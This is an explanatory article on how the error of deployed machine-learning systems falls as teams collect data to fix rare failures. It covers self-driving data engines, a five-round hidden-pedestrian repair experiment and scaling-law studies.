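# Diminishing returns from collecting data to fix rare errors in deployed machine learning

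## Fixing a trained model with data, and what flattening would mean

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. To build an image classifier, engineers collect many pictures, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts millions of numbers, called parameters, until the outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting set of parameters is the trained model. Such models filter spam, steer cars, screen uploads for banned material and answer questions, and after release they all make mistakes that nobody saw beforehand.

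Companies fix many of those mistakes with more data. They look for cases where the model went wrong, collect and label similar ones, add them to the training set, retrain the model and release the new version. Self-driving companies call the industrial form of this cycle a data engine. It is unclear whether each further improvement takes more data than the last once the remaining errors are rare, and if so, how much more.

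### Repairing code and repairing a model

A programmer fixes ordinary code by changing a specific part of it. For example, if a payroll program pays one hour too few on the night the clocks change, the programmer reproduces the error, finds the line that computes shift length, rewrites it, and runs stored tests to check that the bad case is now correct and the other results are unchanged. The fix works for every employee and every future clock change because all those calculations use that line.

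A trained model has no single faulty line of code to correct. The parameters that produce a wrong answer also produce many right ones, and engineers can't tell by inspecting them which to change. Instead, they alter the training examples, retrain the model and check whether its behaviour changed. Checking is also harder than with ordinary code. *Who's the Leader?* (2025), a study of novices debugging machine-learning scripts with ChatGPT, points out that compilation and unit tests can confirm a code fix directly, whereas the best performance a model could reach on a dataset is usually unknown. Developers of machine-learning systems therefore often rely on repeated rounds of experiment, monitoring, retraining and re-evaluation, according to *Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (2026), while a fixed test suite is often enough for ordinary code.

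It is also uncertain how many related errors a data repair will fix. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that retraining on examples similar to an observed error tends to fix that error and little else. The paper cites a fatal 2023 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked firetruck with its lights on, and a 2025 incident involving a parked school bus, also with its lights on. Chang, Shen and colleagues believe Tesla fixed the firetruck case but not the underlying weakness with stopped public-service vehicles that have people nearby. This example is suggestive at best, because they infer the firetruck repair from the absence of further reports. The headlines they cite also name two different Tesla products, Autopilot for the firetruck and FSD for the school-bus incident, in which the car knocked down child-sized dummies. Even without this example,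 there is no guarantee that a data repair will fix related errors, so someone has to measure its effect on them each time.

### The terms, in one driving example

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes two scenes that look almost alike to a self-driving car. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, and the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. In the other, a construction worker holds a pole with a stop sign on top, and the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow".

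Suppose the car pauses for the worker and then drives on while the sign still reads "stop". This behaviour is a **failure**. The **fault** is the defect that causes it: the model does not distinguish a sign in someone's hand from a sign fixed in the ground. The distinction comes from software engineering. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) defines a failure as a run whose outputs do not meet the requirements, and a fault as what engineers must correct to prevent the failure from happening again. Engineers can locate a fault in code, but in a model they infer it from a group of similar failures, and they may draw the boundary of that group in the wrong place.

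Stop signs come in many other awkward forms, such as a paddle held loosely at a crossing guard's side, a folded sign on a school bus, or a picture on a student's T-shirt. The **long tail** is the collection of all such situations, which are individually rare but together make up a large share of the risk.

**Exposure** is how much use the system has had, in miles, messages or hours. It is the denominator of any failure rate, and a count of failures means little without it. A company that halves its failures per mile but drives four times as far will have twice as many failures. Exposure also limits how low a failure rate anyone can measure. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) gives a rule of thumb that testers should drive three to ten times the expected distance between mishaps, so testing for a target of one critical mishap per 100 million miles would take up to a billion miles.

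Suppose the engineers add a few thousand pictures of hand-held signs and retrain the model. The car now waits properly for the construction worker, but it also waits forever at the ordinary stop sign because a pedestrian has a hand on the pole. This is a **regression**, or negative flip, meaning a behaviour that worked before an update and fails after it.

An update that improves a model on average can still cause regressions, where the new version fails cases the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared older and newer versions of several language models. One newer version named the howler monkey as the loudest animal on Earth, where its predecessor had correctly named the blue whale. On HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, the older version in each pair solved between 43 and 125 problems, and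 the newer version failed 10 to 17 of those. These were general upgrades, which change far more than a targeted repair does, so the figures don't show how often a single patch causes regressions. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposes a mechanism for image classifiers. Adding new categories shrinks the distance between old examples and the nearest boundary between categories, so a slight shift of that boundary in retraining can turn a confident, correct answer into a wrong one.

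### Why fault removal slows in software

Debugging ordinary software also brings diminishing returns. Some faults cause failures far more often than others, and these usually appear first, so programmers fix them first. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and fixing one reduces the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, illustrate this with test records from a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew about 3.7-fold, while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

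That account depends on conditions that Bishop and Bloomfield (2003) state for their own model in *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*. Removing one fault leaves the failure rates of the others unchanged, the mix of inputs stays the same, and engineers correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure. Real software sometimes violates these conditions. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can add a new fault, and that the possible damage has no upper limit. A trained model violates the conditions more readily, because retraining affects every behaviour at once. Koopman also reports that training meant to fix an edge case sometimes fails to do so. He suspects that end-to-end learning, in which one model covers most of the path from sensors to driving, makes bad behaviour hard to train away.

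### Three shapes of a repair curve

A repair curve plots the remaining error against the effort spent on repairs, measured in training examples, miles or months. The absolute gains shrink on almost any such curve, since going from 10% error to 5% removes five percentage points and the next halving removes only two and a half. The effort required for each halving is a more informative measure.

Under **exponential decline**, each halving of the error takes the same additional amount of data or effort. Error follows a·e^(−bn), where n is the amount of data or effort and a and b are constants. Musa and Ackerman obtain this curve for software whose faults are all equally likely to cause failures, so each fix lowers the failure rate by the same amount. When some faults are more likely than others to cause failures, Musa and Ackerman's curve falls more slowly.

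Under **power-law slowing**, error follows a·n^(−α), where n is the amount of data and α is the learning-curve exponent. Each halving of the error requires multiplying the total amount of data by 2^(1/α), which is 4 when α is 0.5 and 16 when α is 0.25.

A **plateau** means that error follows a·n^(−α) + c, where n is the amount of data. More data of the same kind brings error closer to c but never below it. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA document, describes a similar pattern in hardware, where early defects decline exponentially and leave a constant failure rate.

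Each curve in the table starts from a model with 10% error after 100,000 training examples, and the entries give the total number of examples needed to reach each lower error rate. The exponential row assumes that error halves with every 100,000 additional examples. The plateau row assumes that error has a floor of 2% and that the part above the floor shrinks at α = 0.5.

| Shape | 5% error | 2.5% error | 1.25% error |
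|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decline | 200,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Power-law slowing, α = 0.5 | 400,000 | 1.6 million | 6.4 million |
| Power-law slowing, α = 0.25 | 1.6 million | 25.6 million | 410 million |
| Plateau, floor at 2% | 711,000 | 25.6 million | never |

The numbers are invented, but the exponents are realistic. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) collects exponents from studies of deep neural networks, and they range from 0.07 to 0.7. In the two lower rows, the slow power law and the plateau reach 2.5% error with exactly the same amount of data, so a team at that point could easily mistake one for the other. If the team then gathers about four times as much data, 100 million examples in all, error would fall to roughly 1.8% under the power law and roughly 2.3% under the plateau. The case for collecting more data depends entirely on this small difference,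 which is expensive to detect.

Theory does not settle which shape to expect. Viering and Loog describe a proof that, when a perfect rule exists and the learner is the best possible, the curve must be exponential, a power law, or arbitrarily slow, depending on the set of rules the learner can choose from. After also reviewing the experiments, they conclude that no single model fits all learning curves.

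A failure rate can also look flat while it is still falling toward zero. Koopman imagines two self-driving systems that each meet an unsafe surprise once per million miles. The first has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, it has met each about ten times, and with luck the engineers have fixed them all. The second has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals 1% of them, and fixing those increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Because its surprises are all equally frequent, the second system's failure rate would fall exponentially as they were fixed, halving about every 69 billion miles, but it would look level in a billion miles of records.

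### When the target moves

All three shapes assume that conditions don't change. Roads, vehicles and the way people use them do change. A spammer rewrites a message because the filter caught the last one. A company may also send its cars to a new city. In each case the older training data no longer fully match the conditions the model faces, and the curve can turn back up.

Software has a milder form of the same problem. Brady, Anderson and Ball emphasise in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* that testing removes only the faults the tests reach. The remaining faults can cause failures if people later use the program differently.

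A system's error rate can level off because the world keeps changing, even while retraining still reduces it. Suppose retraining halves the error at the start of each year, and changes in the world add one percentage point during the year. Starting from 10%, the error would fall to 6%, 4%, 3%, 2.5% and so on, levelling off at 2%. At that level, retraining removes as much error each year as change adds, so the plateau doesn't reflect a limit of the data or the model. If the company stopped retraining, the error would climb again by a point a year.

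The right response to a flattening curve therefore depends on its cause. If error is falling along a slow power law, more data still helps, and the company can calculate the cost in advance. If error has reached a floor, more data of the same kind won't help, and the engineers need better labels, another sensor or a different model. If the conditions the model faces keep changing, the company has to keep paying for repairs indefinitely.

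Which of these shapes do deployed learning systems show, and do they slow down for the same reason software does? In software, most of the delay is the wait for a rare fault to surface, after which changing a few lines can remove it. A learning system has the same wait, but it must then be trained to correct the fault, which may take many more examples than the one that exposed it and may break some behaviour that used to work. Either delay could flatten the curve, so we can't identify the cause from the shape alone.

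## How a data engine finds failures and trains on them

Many of a self-driving car's mistakes have no visible effect. The car may miss a parked bicycle but pass it safely because the lane was clear, and nobody finds out. A data engine therefore has to detect failures before anyone can fix them.

Companies have published a fair amount about how their data engines work but little about how much error each pass removes. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), a university group, published scores after every round of repair in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. The gains shrank quickly for the one kind of dangerous scene they covered in detail.

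### Noticing a failure on the road

The plainest sign of a failure is the driver taking over. If the system is steering and the driver suddenly brakes, the last few seconds of video probably contain a mistake, and the driver's actions are an example of what to do instead. This signal is imperfect because drivers also take over when they change their minds about where to go, and they can't correct mistakes they don't see.

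Engineers add triggers, which are rules that save a short recording whenever some condition holds. Tesla's team had developed more than 200 in four months by June 2021, according to TechTalks' *Tesla AI chief explains why self-driving cars don't need lidar* (2021), a report on a conference talk by Andrej Karpathy. Some triggers fired when two cameras disagreed about an object, or when a camera disagreed with the radar. Others fired on scenes that the engineers expected to be hard, such as tunnel entrances and cars with objects on top. The newsletter Dynamically Typed put the count at 221 and suggested that a truck carrying unlit traffic lights might become another trigger.

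Many of these triggers need a second set of predictions to compare with the car's own, and shadow mode provides one. In shadow mode, a new network runs in customers' cars and makes predictions without controlling anything. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autonomy Day* (2019) describes Karpathy explaining the practice. By 2021, Tesla was comparing the shadow network's output with the older network, the radar and the driver's behaviour, and saving the cases where they disagreed. NVIDIA, which supplied the chips for Tesla's training computer, said the fleet had more than a million cars.

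In shadow mode, the new network never steers, so the car never drifts into the positions that the network's errors would have put it in. Engineers see the network's first mistake but not what that mistake would have led to.

Tesla repeated this loop seven times while building a network to judge distance and speed from cameras alone. The resulting dataset had one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. Karpathy told the conference that with a large, clean and diverse dataset and a large network, "success is guaranteed". But TechTalks gives no error rate for each loop, so its account doesn't show whether the seventh loop improved the network as much as the first.

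An audience member asked Karpathy whether software could invent the triggers. He thought this would be very hard. He said general-purpose triggers would not match the ways the network fails, and that a person has to intuit that tunnels are a problem.

### Searching stored driving

A trigger only catches what happens after engineers install it, but a company may already have years of recordings that contain the same situation. Engineers used to be able to search them only if someone had tagged the right clips beforehand. Newer systems use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images or sentences. The network is trained to give similar lists to a picture of a fallen motorcyclist and the words "fallen motorcyclist", so an engineer can type a description and retrieve the clips with the most similar embeddings.

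*AIDE* (Liang, Su and colleagues, 2024) automates a small data engine for an object detector, the part of a driving system that draws boxes around things and names them. A model that can describe pictures in words looks for objects that the detector has no name for. The system then retrieves more images of that object, labels them automatically and retrains the detector. A language model then proposes varied scenes where the object might appear, and people check the detector's output on them.

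Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, announced a more ambitious version in May 2026. Its tool, Meteor, attempts to automate the step that Karpathy thought needed a person. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes how it works.

Mobileye first indexed millions of hours of driving. Each clip has embeddings for the whole video, for single frames and for single objects. It also has a written description of about 120 words, scores for qualities such as visibility and rarity, and categories such as weather and road type. Meteor, an AI agent with access to this index, then examines a failure and proposes a cause in words. In one of Mobileye's examples, Meteor proposed that the detector relies on seeing a head, torso and legs, and so gives too little weight to a person whose legs are hidden.

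The agent turns this hypothesis into searches such as "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", ranks the results and runs the current model on them. If the model does significantly worse on these clips than on average, the agent accepts the hypothesis and sends the clips to training. If the model does about as well as usual, the original failure was probably a fluke, or the agent guessed the wrong cause. When the archive holds too few examples, Mobileye generates more with a companion tool, Genario, which recreates a failure as synthetic video and varies the light, the weather and the position of obstacles (Mobileye, *Diagnosing the long tail*, 2026).

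The purpose of naming a class is to change what training rewards. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, a measure of error, over all driving. If a motorcyclist lies in the road in one clip out of many millions, a model that gets this scene wrong every time pays almost nothing for it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to minimise a different quantity:

min over θ of max over s of E[loss of model θ on G(s)]

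Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s for a named scenario, G(s) for a collection of variations on it, and E for the average over those variations. The agent looks for the scenario with the worst average, and training then lowers that average. Boosting, an older method, gives more weight to each example the model gets wrong, so a single wrong label can derail it. Averaging over many variations protects against this.

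Meteor's check on variations addresses Chang, Shen and colleagues' complaint that data repairs are too narrow, because the agent tests for a wider class of errors before anyone trains on it. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as one the agent can name, so a weakness that doesn't correspond to any describable scene would go unrepaired. Neither of Mobileye's posts gives an error rate before and after a repair, so how well Meteor works in practice is unknown outside the company.

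### Labels, retraining and the tests before release

Recorded clips are of little use for training until people or software have labelled them. Tesla did much of this automatically. Software in a data centre can use later frames of a video to label earlier ones, so a clear view of a car at second eight can help it label the same car in a dust cloud at second three. It can also use networks too large to run in a vehicle. People then cleaned up the results, though Karpathy did not say how much work that took.

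The next step is to train on the new examples, but a handful of them can have little effect when mixed with many old ones. The supplement to *AIDE* describes this problem. The researchers retrained the detector each time people had corrected 10, 20 and 30 images, but mixing so few images evenly with a large number of machine-labelled ones caused problems. Developers can show the model the rare examples more often, but this may distort its behaviour on other inputs.

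In the main experiment, Liang and colleagues scored the detector by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both finding objects and avoiding false detections. The detector scored 12.0 on the new kinds of object, and 14.2 after a round of human correction. When the researchers left machine-made labels for familiar objects out of the new training images, the score on those objects fell to 1.58. Images labelled only for the new object still contain ordinary cars and pedestrians, and training treats these unlabelled objects as background, so the detector learns to ignore them.

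This is a large regression, and a simple test would catch it. Smaller regressions are harder to see, so the cycle needs a growing set of tests. In one of the six steps that Dynamically Typed lists for Tesla, engineers turned wrong predictions into unit tests, small checks that every later version has to pass. A company can also require a new version to match the old one on ordinary driving before release, though an average score alone would hide regressions like those that Sheng and Lu found in language models.

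### Five rounds on one hidden pedestrian

Luo and colleagues had no fleet to collect failures from, so they built the failures themselves. They wanted to teach three existing driving models to cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are vision-language-action models, which plan a path from camera images and a navigation instruction. LAW also plans from camera images but does not use language.

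The researchers turned 140 recorded street scenes into editable three-dimensional reconstructions, then inserted a parked vehicle and a walking pedestrian. They paired each scene with a control that was identical except that no pedestrian stepped out. A simple program generated the correct driving for every pair. It slowed to 4 metres per second before reaching the parked vehicle and held that speed while passing it. If a pedestrian appeared, it braked half a second later, waited for the person to cross, and drove on.

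Difficulty was graded by how many seconds the car had before a collision when the pedestrian first came into view, in four bins: 1.10 to 1.15, 1.15 to 1.35, 1.35 to 1.60, and 1.60 to 2.00. Stopping in time takes hard braking of about 5.0 to 5.7 metres per second squared in the shortest bin and gentle braking in the longest.

The researchers trained the model in rounds. The first used 500 new pedestrian scenes and each later one used 400, all with their controls. Scenes from earlier rounds made up at most a tenth of the generated examples, and 80% of the training mix came from ordinary recorded driving, to protect what the model already did well. After each round, the researchers ran the model on a fixed development set and measured how often it failed in each difficulty bin. Bins where it failed more often got a larger share of the next round's scenes. The researchers kept a new version only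 if it scored higher than the previous one on the development set.

The final scores come from a test set of 200 pairs, 50 in each bin, that played no part in these decisions. The researchers had the model plan a path at several moments around the pedestrian's appearance, 1,089 in all, and checked whether each path would touch the pedestrian. The collision-free rate is the share of those moments when the planned path would miss the pedestrian.

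| Round | AutoVLA | Change | ReCogDrive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.261 | | 0.390 | |
| 1 | 0.396 | +0.135 | 0.667 | +0.277 |
| 2 | 0.519 | +0.123 | 0.708 | +0.041 |
| 3 | 0.544 | +0.025 | 0.751 | +0.043 |
| 4 | 0.578 | +0.034 | 0.746 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.579 | +0.001 | 0.765 | +0.019 |

Both models improved a great deal, mostly in the early rounds. ReCogDrive's error fell by 45% in the first round, from 0.610 to 0.333, and the next four rounds together cut the remaining error by 29%. AutoVLA improved at a steady pace for two rounds and then slowed sharply.

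The changes in the later rounds are too small to trust individually. The 95% confidence intervals for rounds 2 and 5 overlap for both models, although round 5 is clearly above round 1. The intervals also account only for the choice of test scenes, and a second training run with the same settings might give somewhat different scores.

The third model, LAW, shows why the collision-free rate should be read alongside distance driven. Before any training, LAW had a collision-free rate of 0.967 because it hardly moved. In the control scenes, it covered 11% of the distance that the expert program did. After one round of training, it covered 88% of the expert's distance, and its collision-free rate fell to 0.786. Over four more rounds, the rate stayed between 0.785 and 0.796.

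AutoVLA and ReCogDrive also learned something narrower than the score suggests, which was to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle, as the program does in every scene. ReCogDrive did this 30% of the time before training and 63% afterwards. The share of cases in which it braked further once the pedestrian appeared rose only from 4.5% to 18.5%. Approaching parked vehicles more slowly is safer, but five rounds of training had mostly not fixed how the car responds to a person in the road, which was the fault they targeted.

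### Better scores from worse driving

Luo and colleagues then used ReCogDrive to test their method with one part removed at a time. Three of these removals raised the collision-free rate but made the model worse overall.

Leaving out the controls, which are scenes where nobody steps out, produced the largest jump in the rate, from 0.751 to 0.944. Without them, the model learned to brake indiscriminately. On an empty road, it covered 22% of the expert's distance, compared with 67% with the controls. It would still have met the researchers' 10% limit on unnecessary braking, with a score of 5%, because that measure covers only the first half-second of each plan and the model slowed down later.

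Leaving out the ordinary driving data raised the rate to 0.796 but increased the error on ordinary driving by 41%. When ordinary driving made up half the mix, that error rose by about 4% and the rate was 0.767. The researchers had also filtered out faulty scenes, such as those where the pedestrian was visible too early or was too small to recognise. Without this filter the rate was 0.804, but the model braked less often in response to the pedestrian and drove more timidly when there was none.

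Another set of experiments tested whether the choice of scenes in each round matters. All of them used hidden-pedestrian scenes and 100,000 training steps. When the researchers gave every difficulty bin an equal share, or drew scenes at random, the rate stalled near 0.69. Providing the same scenes all at once instead of in rounds made little difference, with rates of 0.695 for equal shares and 0.676 for random draws. Allocating scenes by the failures measured after round 1, without later updating the allocation, gave a rate of 0.723. Updating the allocation after every round gave 0.751.

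So following the failures helped by about six percentage points. The benefit of updating them is less certain, because the interval around 0.751 (0.715 to 0.787) includes the frozen version's score. These comparisons also don't test ordinary driving data as an alternative, because even the random scheme drew from scenes built to contain the failure.

Rejecting bad versions mattered about as much. When the researchers accepted every new version regardless of its development score, the fourth round lowered the test rate from 0.751 to 0.701. The additional targeted data had made the model worse at what the data were meant to improve, and the next round would have started from that worse model.

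### What the repairs did to other behaviour

A deployed system needs many repairs, so the effort the second one takes matters as much as the effort the first one takes. Luo and colleagues taught the same two models to stop at stop signs and give way to crossing traffic, over four rounds. They ran this training once starting from the original models and once from the versions already trained on hidden pedestrians. The main score is how often the planned stop falls in the right place before the line.

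| Model | Starting point | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | original | 0.100 | 0.897 |
| AutoVLA | after pedestrian training | 0.215 | 0.599 |
| ReCogDrive | original | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| ReCogDrive | after pedestrian training | 0.003 | 0.358 |

Both models learned the second skill more slowly when it was added to the first. They mostly kept the first skill, with AutoVLA's collision-free rate slipping from 0.579 to 0.569 and ReCogDrive's from 0.765 to 0.733. Keeping it left less training for the second skill, since half of the generated examples were pedestrian scenes. The stopping scores are unreliable because the test set contains only ten independent approaches to a stop line. When ReCogDrive started from the original model, its score went from 0.659 to 0.457 and back up to 0.667 in consecutive rounds. Still, the second skill was learned more slowly in both models,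 and by a wide margin. If this holds for a tenth or a hundredth skill, each repair would take more training as the number of earlier repairs grows, which is not necessarily true of fixing software faults.

The other side effect was more dangerous. All the pedestrian scores so far come from open-loop tests, in which the car is on the expert's path each time the model makes a plan. In a closed-loop test, the model drives. The simulator carries out the first half-second of the model's plan, shows it the new view and prompts it for another plan, so small errors can build up.

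Five rounds of open-loop training more than doubled AutoVLA's collision-free rate in open-loop tests, but in closed-loop tests the share of runs in which it hit the pedestrian rose from 35.6% before training to 74.9% after. Teams that tested only in open loop would have released it as an improvement. ReCogDrive did not show this reversal, and its collision rate fell from 43.6% to 9.8%.

Luo and colleagues repaired the damage by training in closed loop. They let each model drive in the simulator, and the expert program supplied the plan it should have made from each position it reached. After two rounds, AutoVLA's collisions fell to 12.3%, and the share of runs in which it got past safely rose from 22.7% to 78.5%. ReCogDrive's share rose from 42.9% to 85.9%.

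Even this repair lowered ReCogDrive's open-loop score from 0.765 to 0.534, possibly because closed-loop training depends mainly on the first step of each plan. The difference may have carried over to a real van on a test track, where a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board came out from behind a parked vehicle. The original model got past safely in one of five trials, the open-loop version in four, and the closed-loop version in two. With so few trials, two equally good models would differ by at least as much as one against four about a fifth of the time.

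In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop much closer to a commercial product. They found failures in recorded driving, rebuilt them as simulations, generated harder variations and trained on those by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes instead of copying an expert. On a Huawei production system that had learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving, this cut simulated collisions by up to 45.5%. They also report that performance on rare dangerous scenes levels off quickly as ordinary training data grow, and that their targeted training helped as much as collecting about 14 times as much ordinary data. The car then drove about 200 km in Shanghai without a driver having to take over. This is a short test, since a car that needed help every 67 km on average would still complete it without help about one time in twenty.

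### Twenty rounds of hard examples for a language model

An older experiment, *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021), followed a repair loop for much longer. The model's task was to read a short passage and decide whether a given statement follows from it. People wrote statements to fool the current model, the researchers retrained the model on them, and the writers then tried to fool the new version. A comparison group wrote statements without trying to fool a model.

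After four rounds of the loop, models trained on the ordinary statements still did better than those trained on the hard ones. After 20 rounds, the model trained on the hard statements made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, on a test set that experts had put together. It scored 84.4%, and people scored 93.2%.

If the researchers had stopped at round 4, they would have concluded that hunting for failures doesn't work. Perhaps the writers' early tricks were too specific to the model they faced to teach it much in general. Early rounds were a poor guide to later ones, so Luo and colleagues' five rounds could understate or overstate the gains from further rounds.

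Wallace and colleagues stopped at round 20 because the scores were leveling off, with almost nine points still separating the model from people. They had used only a small set of passages, so the writers may have been running out of new things to say about them. Further rounds on fresh passages could have produced a quite different curve from further rounds on the same ones.

### Why five rounds cannot settle the shape

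In their experiment, Luo and colleagues could generate a hidden pedestrian whenever they wanted, so they never had to wait for a rare failure to appear. The gains in their scores still shrank, so the slowdown must have come from the work of correcting the model. A company with a fleet would also have to wait for the failures to occur.

ReCogDrive's error could be falling along a slow power law or approaching a floor. The total number of pedestrian scenes generated after each round was 500, 900, 1,300, 1,700 and 2,100. When the error is plotted against these totals, a curve of either kind can pass through the first and last points, although the two curves are quite different.

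- A power law with no floor: error = 0.333 × (n/500)^(−0.24)
- A plateau with a floor at 14%: error = 0.14 + 0.19 × (n/500)^(−0.5)

Here n is the number of scenes. Both curves pass within about 1.5 percentage points of the three scores in between, while the confidence interval around each score extends roughly four points either way. At 21,000 scenes, ten times as many, the power law gives an error of about 14% and the plateau about 17%. Getting there would take 47 more rounds of 400 scenes, and distinguishing the two curves with confidence would require a test set with many more than the present 20 street scenes. The difference matters because the model would reach 5% error after about 1.35 million scenes under the power law but never under the plateau.

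The number of scenes only roughly measures how much data each model learned from, because each round started from the last accepted version and trained mostly on its newest scenes. Results on a single kind of scene also can't show how error would fall across a long tail of different scenes.

Some possible causes of a floor in the error rate can be tested directly, which would take less work than running more rounds to look for the floor. Luo and colleagues trained only the part of ReCogDrive that plans the path and froze the part that interprets the camera image. If the frozen part sometimes misses a half-hidden pedestrian, more scenes won't teach the planner to respond. Training the frozen part too would show whether the error drops.

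## How error falls as the training set grows

Luo and colleagues ran too few rounds to tell whether error was falling as a slow power law or leveling off at a floor. Other researchers have traced much longer curves by training the same kind of model on more and more data, in some cases up to a thousand times the starting amount. They mostly added ordinary data, not examples chosen to fix a particular failure, so their curves describe how error falls when a company simply keeps collecting data.

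### The formula and the price of halving

Researchers usually fit some version of the plateau curve to the results:

error(n) = E + B·n^(−α)

As before, n is the amount of training data and α is the learning-curve exponent. E is the error floor. Wrong labels, ambiguous examples and a model that is too small can all contribute to it. The error above the floor, B·n^(−α), is called the reducible error, and B sets its scale.

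Halving the reducible error takes 2^(1/α) times the data, so the data required grows quickly as α shrinks. The multiple is 4 when α is 0.5, 32 when α is 0.2, and about 1,000 when α is 0.1. A team with 1,000 hours of driving would need 4,000 hours in total if α is 0.5 and about a million if α is 0.1.

If a model's error has a floor that more data can't lower, halving the error above the floor cuts the total by less than half. For example, if a model has 5% error and the floor is 4%, halving the error above the floor brings the total down to 4.5%.

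### From speech recognition to language models

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, measured these curves across several tasks. They cut each dataset into subsets, each roughly twice the size of the one before, and searched for the best model at every size. The last column below follows from their exponents.

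| Task and measure | α | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Images, right answer not among five guesses | 0.488 | 4 times |
| Images, first guess wrong | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech, wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| German to English, wrong words or word pieces | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next word, average loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

The two image rows come from the same networks and the same pictures, so the exponent depends partly on what counts as an error.

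Hestness and colleagues also kept some models at a fixed size while adding data. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million stayed close to the main trend for much longer. A team that saw only the smallest model's curve might have concluded that more recordings were useless, when it needed a bigger model to benefit from them.

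In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) extended the work to much larger language models. They measured cross-entropy loss, which is high when a model gives little probability to the word that comes next. With datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), they found an α of about 0.095. At that rate, halving the loss takes about 1,500 times as much data.

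Their formula had no floor term E, although they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Leaving out the floor makes α look smaller than it is. If the floor makes up half of the current loss, only the other half is shrinking, so a curve with an α of 0.2 is only as steep at that point as a curve with no floor and an α of 0.1.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put the floor back and gave model size its own term:

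loss(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the penalty for limited model size, and the third is the penalty for limited training data. Here β corresponds to α in the simpler formula.

Hoffmann and colleagues' results overturned earlier advice from Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute, the total arithmetic done in training, to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. The difference came largely from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same fixed schedule for every model, which made shorter runs look worse than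 they could have been. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, a model four times its size that had been trained with the same compute on 300 billion tokens. So even a curve that was smooth across several orders of magnitude depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

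The evidence for power laws is also weaker than the name "scaling law" suggests. Viering and Loog point out that Hestness and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues did not test rival formulas, and they consider the power law only a good candidate.

### Waymo's 84 models

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has made similar measurements for driving. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, about 5.6 million miles. Each model receives the road layout, the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users over the past five seconds, but no camera images. It predicts how eight of those road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The loss is again cross-entropy, which here measures how little probability the model gave to the movements that followed.

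Baniodeh and colleagues trained models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters at seven compute budgets, the largest more than 100 times the smallest. Each budget could go toward a larger model or more training examples. The researchers tried several ways to divide it, estimated the best one, and recorded the lowest loss at each budget.

That loss fell roughly as a power law of compute. A pure power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the points curved, and a formula with an added constant fitted them significantly better. The constant is a floor on the loss, and it may come from real unpredictability in traffic. The researchers lean towards other explanations: the limited dataset, the limited information given to the models, and training examples that overlap heavily because they start only 1.5 seconds apart in the same recording. If they are right, a team could lower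 the floor even if traffic remained just as unpredictable.

The best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models at the same compute, and needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. With ten times the compute, their best split is a model about 4.3 times larger and a dataset about 2.8 times larger. The curve therefore applies to a company that enlarges both, and one that adds data but keeps the same model in its cars should expect a smaller improvement.

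To see whether lower loss meant better driving, the researchers adapted the models to plan a car's route and tested them in 30-second driving simulations. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. They also tuned the models to be about equally assertive, so that a model could not score well just by driving cautiously. As compute increased, the number of failures fell in much the same way as the loss had, again towards a constant.

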